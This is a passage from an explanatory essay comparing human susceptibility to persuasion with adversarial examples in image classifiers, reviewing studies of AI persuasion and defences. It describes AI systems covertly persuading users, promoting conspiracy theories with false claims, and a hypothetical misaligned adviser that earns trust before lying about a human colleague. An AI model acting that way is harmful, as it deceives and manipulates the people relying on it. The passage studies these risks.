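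Detailed procedures may also work better than general advice to reflect, as they did in the card experiments. After their study of detective debates, Liu and colleagues suggested having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before they decide. They had not tested this in debates, but they noted that checklists had reduced disagreement between judges in other settings. Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, though, because judges who follow the same checklist may all overlook whatever it leaves out.

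### Warnings given in advance

Psychological inoculation, or "prebunking", teaches people to recognise misleading techniques before they encounter them, usually through a short video or game. People can do well on a test of spotting false news by calling everything false, so researchers need to measure both how well people distinguish true from false and how suspicious they are. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) measured both across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Videos and games each made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general.

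Research on inoculation is the best evidence that any of these remedies improves judgement instead of just making people more sceptical of every argument, but it comes mostly from experiments rather than everyday life. The American Psychological Association notes in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* that few field studies exist and that some inoculation may slightly reduce trust in ambiguous but genuine news. Inoculation also depends on knowing the techniques in advance, whereas a search for whatever persuades people can find techniques that nobody has identified.

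A much shorter warning can also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a language model that usually argued against their view. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct such models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference.

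General warnings did not help people with the card illusions or reliably change the effect of repetition. Warnings about a persuader probably work better because they give people grounds to discount everything it says, even if they can't find a particular mistake. The card problems had no persuader to distrust. But people who discount a source may reject its good arguments along with its bad ones, and political questions without an agreed answer can't show whether they discounted the right ones. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) raises the same concern that a role-playing exercise that made people harder for AI to persuade might also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to be more physically active.

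### Refusing to be moved

The most extreme defence is to hear a convincing argument and not change your mind at all. Scott Alexander names this defence in the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young reader, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals. The cycle ended when Alexander read other unorthodox historians, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. At least some of them had to be wrong, so Alexander could not trust the feeling of being convinced on this subject and decided to believe the professors.

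If arguments for false claims are as likely to convince you as arguments for true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a convincing argument should not change your opinion. A persuader who can search through enough arguments can bring the ratio down to about 1 even for a good judge. The judge in the earlier example accepts 30% of arguments for true claims and 1% of arguments for false ones, which gives a ratio of 30. The ratio fell to 1.01 once the persuader could try 500 arguments.

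In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that you can know an argument is misleading even if every step seems compelling and you cannot find the flaw, and that you then shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly. Someone who sees an algebraic proof that 1 equals 2 is in this position until they notice the division by zero. Fantl also thinks that lacking expertise can make it easier to know that an argument is misleading. If you would notice only 10% of the flaws in arguments on a subject, and never imagine flaws in sound ones, then finding none favours an argument by just 1.1 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 for an expert who would notice 95%.

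Both positions need some independent reason to think the conclusion is false. Without one, refusing to be persuaded preserves people's existing beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. A persuader can also avoid the defence by choosing a falsehood that sounds ordinary.

### What refusal costs

A judge who refuses all arguments for surprising claims also rejects the sound ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 surprising claims are true, and that the judge in the earlier example reads one argument for each claim. The judge will accept about 3 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. Refusing them all would avoid 10 errors but lose 3 truths, which may be a mistake if one of those truths is an important discovery. If every claim had a persuader who could try 100 arguments, the judge would accept all 10 true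 claims and about 630 false ones, and refusal would be much easier to defend.

In the quiz where Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for assigned answers, its arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy only slightly more than its arguments for right answers raised it. People would have done better to ignore Claude completely only if it argued for the wrong answer more than about 45% of the time. Most people's advisers are probably wrong less often than that.

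Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers somewhat less accurate on unaltered pictures, because some of the faint patterns they learn to ignore are useful there. Readers who ignore a helpful but easily faked sign also lose accuracy when no one is faking it. In the earlier example, an editor made every unsound argument easy to follow, which reduced the accuracy of a reader who believed only easy arguments from 80% to 40%. A reader who ignored ease and tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, with or without the editor. A reader who refuses to be persuaded by any argument is like a classifier that labels every picture "cat", whose answer no alteration can change but which contains no information about the picture.

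Irving's debate protocol has a similar trade-off, because letting the opponent overrule more of the judge's answers blocks more false claims but also more true ones.

Alexander accepts that people who still follow arguments to their conclusions, though more likely to become cranks or worse, are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. Alexander therefore limits the refusal to notoriously deceptive kinds of argument in unfamiliar fields. In a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander advises trusting experts over your own judgement as a first approximation, but persuaders exploit that rule too. One newspaper reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers, implying that most opposed them. Only 19% opposed them, and the rest were unsure or had not answered.

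The same post suggests a milder response than refusal: admit that an argument seems overwhelming, remember that false theories often seem that way, and leave the question open. This also has a drawback, since it can leave many questions undecided. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the verdicts that people gave with at least 85% confidence were more accurate than the rest, but they made up only 27.6% of the total.

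## Where the comparison with classifiers fails

A reader can leave a question undecided, but an ordinary image classifier has to pick a label. People also differ from classifiers in other ways, some of which affect how easily a persuader could mislead them.

### Changing an argument changes the evidence

The altered panda picture still shows a panda, so it contains everything the classifier needs to label it correctly. Changing an argument changes what it says, and a reader may be right to respond differently. Suppose someone adds to a weak argument for a drug the claim that it halved deaths in a trial of 4,000 patients. Readers with good reason to trust the author should become more confident that the drug works. If the author invented the trial, the readers' reasoning is still sound, and they could not discover from the text alone that the trial never happened.

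An argument that cites an invented trial to show that an ineffective drug works still counts as adversarial, because the definition depends on whether the conclusion is true. But its readers need to look up the trial to correct their mistake, whereas a classifier needs to make better use of the picture it already has.

People agree that changes to a picture below a certain size leave the object in it the same. A size limit doesn't work for text, because a single sentence about an invented trial can transform the evidence.

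The best substitute for a size limit is probably to allow only rewordings that keep every claim and step of the argument the same. If a reader accepts one version and rejects the other, at least one verdict is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran something close to this test when they gave philosophers a disaster problem. The philosophers were much less likely to choose the gamble when the problem described the outcomes as lives saved instead of deaths. So a slight change in wording can sometimes change a careful reader's answer. But the researchers chose a problem already known for this effect, so the result doesn't show that rewording would change answers to most questions.

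### Mistakes about values

In the 2018 discussion of Wei Dai's comparison, one participant asked how a person's values could be mistaken when there is nothing else to check them against. Experiments on political persuasion face the same problem, because they usually measure only how much people's agreement with a policy changes.

Researchers can still detect some mistakes about values. Someone who gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same case has made at least one mistake. Many opinions about policy also depend on factual claims, so researchers can check those claims, tell people which ones are false, and ask for their opinions again. If people then drop a view, it was a mistake by their own standards.

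These tests fail when an argument contains no false claims but changes the standards people judge by, which was part of Dai's worry. There is no agreed way to count such errors. Experiments on political opinion can therefore measure how strongly a persuader influences people, but not how often it leads them into error.

### Asking questions, getting help and remembering

Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that explicit reasoning should help people notice when something is trying to trick them. They can also ask questions, consult others and remember who has fooled them before. Dai doubted that such checks would work against a much stronger search. Later experiments have tested several of these abilities.

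Letting readers ask questions seems to help the persuader more than the readers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had some people in the UK read a 200-word persuasive message and others discuss the issue with the model that wrote it. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. People in a conversation can raise objections, but doing so also tells the persuader which ones to answer.

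People are also poor at noticing false claims in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their ratings barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

Memory protects people better, provided they find out when they were wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people given this feedback learned to distrust an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer, but they kept relying on one that had been right. After arguing for the correct answer in four conversations, that assistant argued for a false one with 24 people and moved their confidence towards it by an estimated 46 points. An assistant that had been right only half the time moved 21 people by 23 points. These groups are small, and each person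 had been unsure about the last question. Still, a persuader that can be honest for a while can avoid arousing distrust before it starts to mislead people, much like the greedy adversary in the trust game.

The best evidence for Shah's side is that correcting a model's misleading arguments can undo their effect on belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants who had heard the case for the theory then learned from the researchers that the model had misled them, and a second conversation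 corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

In another of the experiments, one participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. Nobody can correct an ordinary image classifier's mistake by explaining it to the classifier. However, the participant's correction came immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false and admitted the deception. Outside an experiment, somebody has to notice that a person has been misled before they can correct the mistake.

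Consulting other people helps only if they rely on different sources. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser, after a long record of good advice, falsely reports that a trusted human adviser is disloyal. The politician checks the claim, as a careful person would. A colleague, a think-tank report and messages from voters all seem to support it, but much of this support traces back to the same AI. Ordinary checks could plausibly fail together in this way.

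### Reasoning about unfamiliar things

Shah also pointed out that classifiers fail close to their training data, while explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. People have used it to work out the structure of atoms and the age of the universe.

Success in science is weaker evidence of resistance to persuasion than it seems. An astronomer may face unfamiliar problems, but nobody chose them to exploit the astronomer's mistakes, as a persuader chooses arguments. A judge can do well on a huge range of problems that nobody selected and still fail on the few that a search finds. The network trained to tell two spheres apart answered 10 million unselected problems correctly, and a search still found some that it got wrong.

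Much of that success also came from many people checking each other over years. Dai thought people might eventually reach correct judgements through explicit reasoning, given enough time and friendly discussion, but perhaps only the small fraction who are especially good at it. A single judge with ten minutes to read an argument has few of these advantages.

People also fail on familiar kinds of problems. The puzzle about the king and the ace uses two short sentences about playing cards, and people do well on others that look much like it. Classifiers also fail far from their training data, as when a network labelled a golden blob a bagel. Both can therefore fail on familiar and unfamiliar cases, but illusions like the card puzzle are rare among simple inferences, while an ordinary classifier's errors near its training pictures have no similar limit.

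### Weaknesses that come from useful signals

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that a fooled classifier is often responding to a real pattern that people can't see. The comparison so far assumes that it is responding to something meaningless.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number a program can calculate from an input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let *y* be +1 for inputs in one category and −1 for inputs in the other. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* × *f* is above zero, which means it helps predict the category. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

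To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph very slightly so that a classifier put it in a different category, then changed its label to match. A person would see thousands of labelling mistakes, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on only these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

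| How the researchers chose the new labels | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Kept the original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. With the fixed rule, everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations added. Those patterns therefore carry real information about ordinary photographs. This also helps explain transfer, in which an alteration that misleads one network often misleads another, because networks trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with pictures made for a different network.

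Ease of reading fits this definition in the earlier example of sound and unsound arguments. Let *y* be +1 for a sound argument and −1 for an unsound one, and let *f* be +1 for an easy argument and −1 for a difficult one. If there are equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, and 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are easy, the average of *y* × *f* is 0.6. If an editor then makes every unsound argument easy, the average falls to −0.2. Ease is therefore useful but non-robust, and readers were right to rely on it before the editor's changes.

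"Blind spot" is a misleading name for a weakness like this, because the judge responds to a real cue, which the persuader imitates. Judges who have never met can share the weakness if they learned from similar experience.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have causes other than real patterns. The human equivalent of an adversarial bug would be one reader's quirk, and an argument that exploited it would be of little use against anyone else.

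Buckner (2020) points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a pattern can be real and help with prediction without belonging to the thing we want to know about. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of a bright light, but the flare comes from the camera. Similarly, professional formatting may accompany sound research because journals require it, but it isn't part of what makes research sound.

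### Does persuasion work through exploits or through content?

Attacking a classifier is more like persuading people through their reasoning errors than like persuading them with information. But the largest experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, some of it false.

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with an AI system or a human persuader. AI raised agreement by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. Coaching them against the AI that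 had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, AI increased charity donations over a control conversation by more than three times as much as the canvassers did.

The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points), and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

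Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. After the researchers controlled for this number, AI no longer had a significant advantage. But the limit on AI changed the speed and length of its responses as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't prove that the claims alone made the difference.

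Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more people, and their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case, which would be persuasion by content. People may instead take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which a persuader can exploit as it can exploit ease. Or more claims may improve the chance that at least one appeals to a given reader. If each claim had a 5% chance of doing so, 12 claims would succeed 46% of the time and 37 claims 85% of the time. The persuader would then be searching for a winning argument within a single conversation, and the reader would see every attempt.

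Accuracy seems to matter little to persuasiveness. The total number of claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. In the 2025 experiments, with 76,977 people and 707 political issues, more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions.

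Those experiments also included a direct search for persuasive replies, which had a modest effect on people. The researchers trained a surrogate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. With commercial models, the persuasive effect rose by 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for selection to make much difference.

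False claims may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than what convinces people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. However, plenty of facts support most political positions, so a persuader has little need to invent any.

Conspiracy theories are a better test, because fact-checking rated 91% of those in Costello and colleagues' study as false. The standard GPT-4o raised belief in them by 11.9 points. In a separate experiment, it was told to use only accurate arguments and raised belief by 4.6 points, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective. Falsehoods therefore seem to matter much more when the conclusion is false. The model still raised belief under that instruction, so a persuader can promote a false conclusion with mostly true claims, presumably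 by choosing which ones to mention.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford considers the hopeful view that truth should have an advantage if facts persuade people best. He also considers the pessimistic view that rival sides may then compete to select or invent facts, making facts in general less valuable as evidence. He expects facts to lose some of their value but not all of it. Costello and colleagues' first experiment fits that view. On average the model was about as persuasive when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one, but 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against, compared with 7% when it argued for.

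### Is there a low ceiling on persuasion?

Some researchers doubt that even a very capable persuader could achieve much more than people already do. One reason is that social situations are unpredictable and feedback is slow, so there may be little skill to acquire. Sales, for example, depend heavily on finding the right customers and making many attempts. The 2026 experiments partly support this view, since the human persuaders within each group differed little and coaching barely helped.

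The same experiments show that human ability does not set the limit on persuasion. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. A search is also well suited to making many attempts.

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

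Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a broader measure of opinion, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth as large as the open one.

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to argue its case, since it mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject. But even among people who encountered its arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, so lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. Brief remarks may persuade less than a sustained discussion. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

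Velez and colleagues warn that their results could overstate or understate how well covert persuasion works. They chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, but they gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. In an earlier part of the study, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinions about five times as far as the covert arguments for or against basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work when people discuss the subject.

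In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon argues that AI is nowhere near deciding elections by mass persuasion. The chatbot experiment supports that view, but it is less reassuring about people whose job is to evaluate an AI system's arguments, because they can't avoid the subject and they see the whole argument. Knowing that the system is trying to persuade them may not protect them either, since participants in the open conversation clearly recognised this about the chatbot and still moved by 21 points.

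The comparison is also limited by how long the effects last. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That fading may not help a judge who has to decide the same day. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

Larger models may not quickly increase the maximum persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion, though two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. The estimate for the combined settings was 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that imply hard psychological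 limits on persuasion, but their experiments did not find where those limits are.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* grants that AI will probably not convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but argues that a persuader can do serious harm with a claim that is only slightly surprising, such as the one about the disloyal adviser, if the listener has good reason to trust the source. No experiment has tested an AI adviser that has given good advice for years.

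A few people's opinions can also shift much more than the average. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points towards believing it. At that rate, a persuader who tried ten people would have about a 50% chance of moving at least one of them that far, if their responses were independent.
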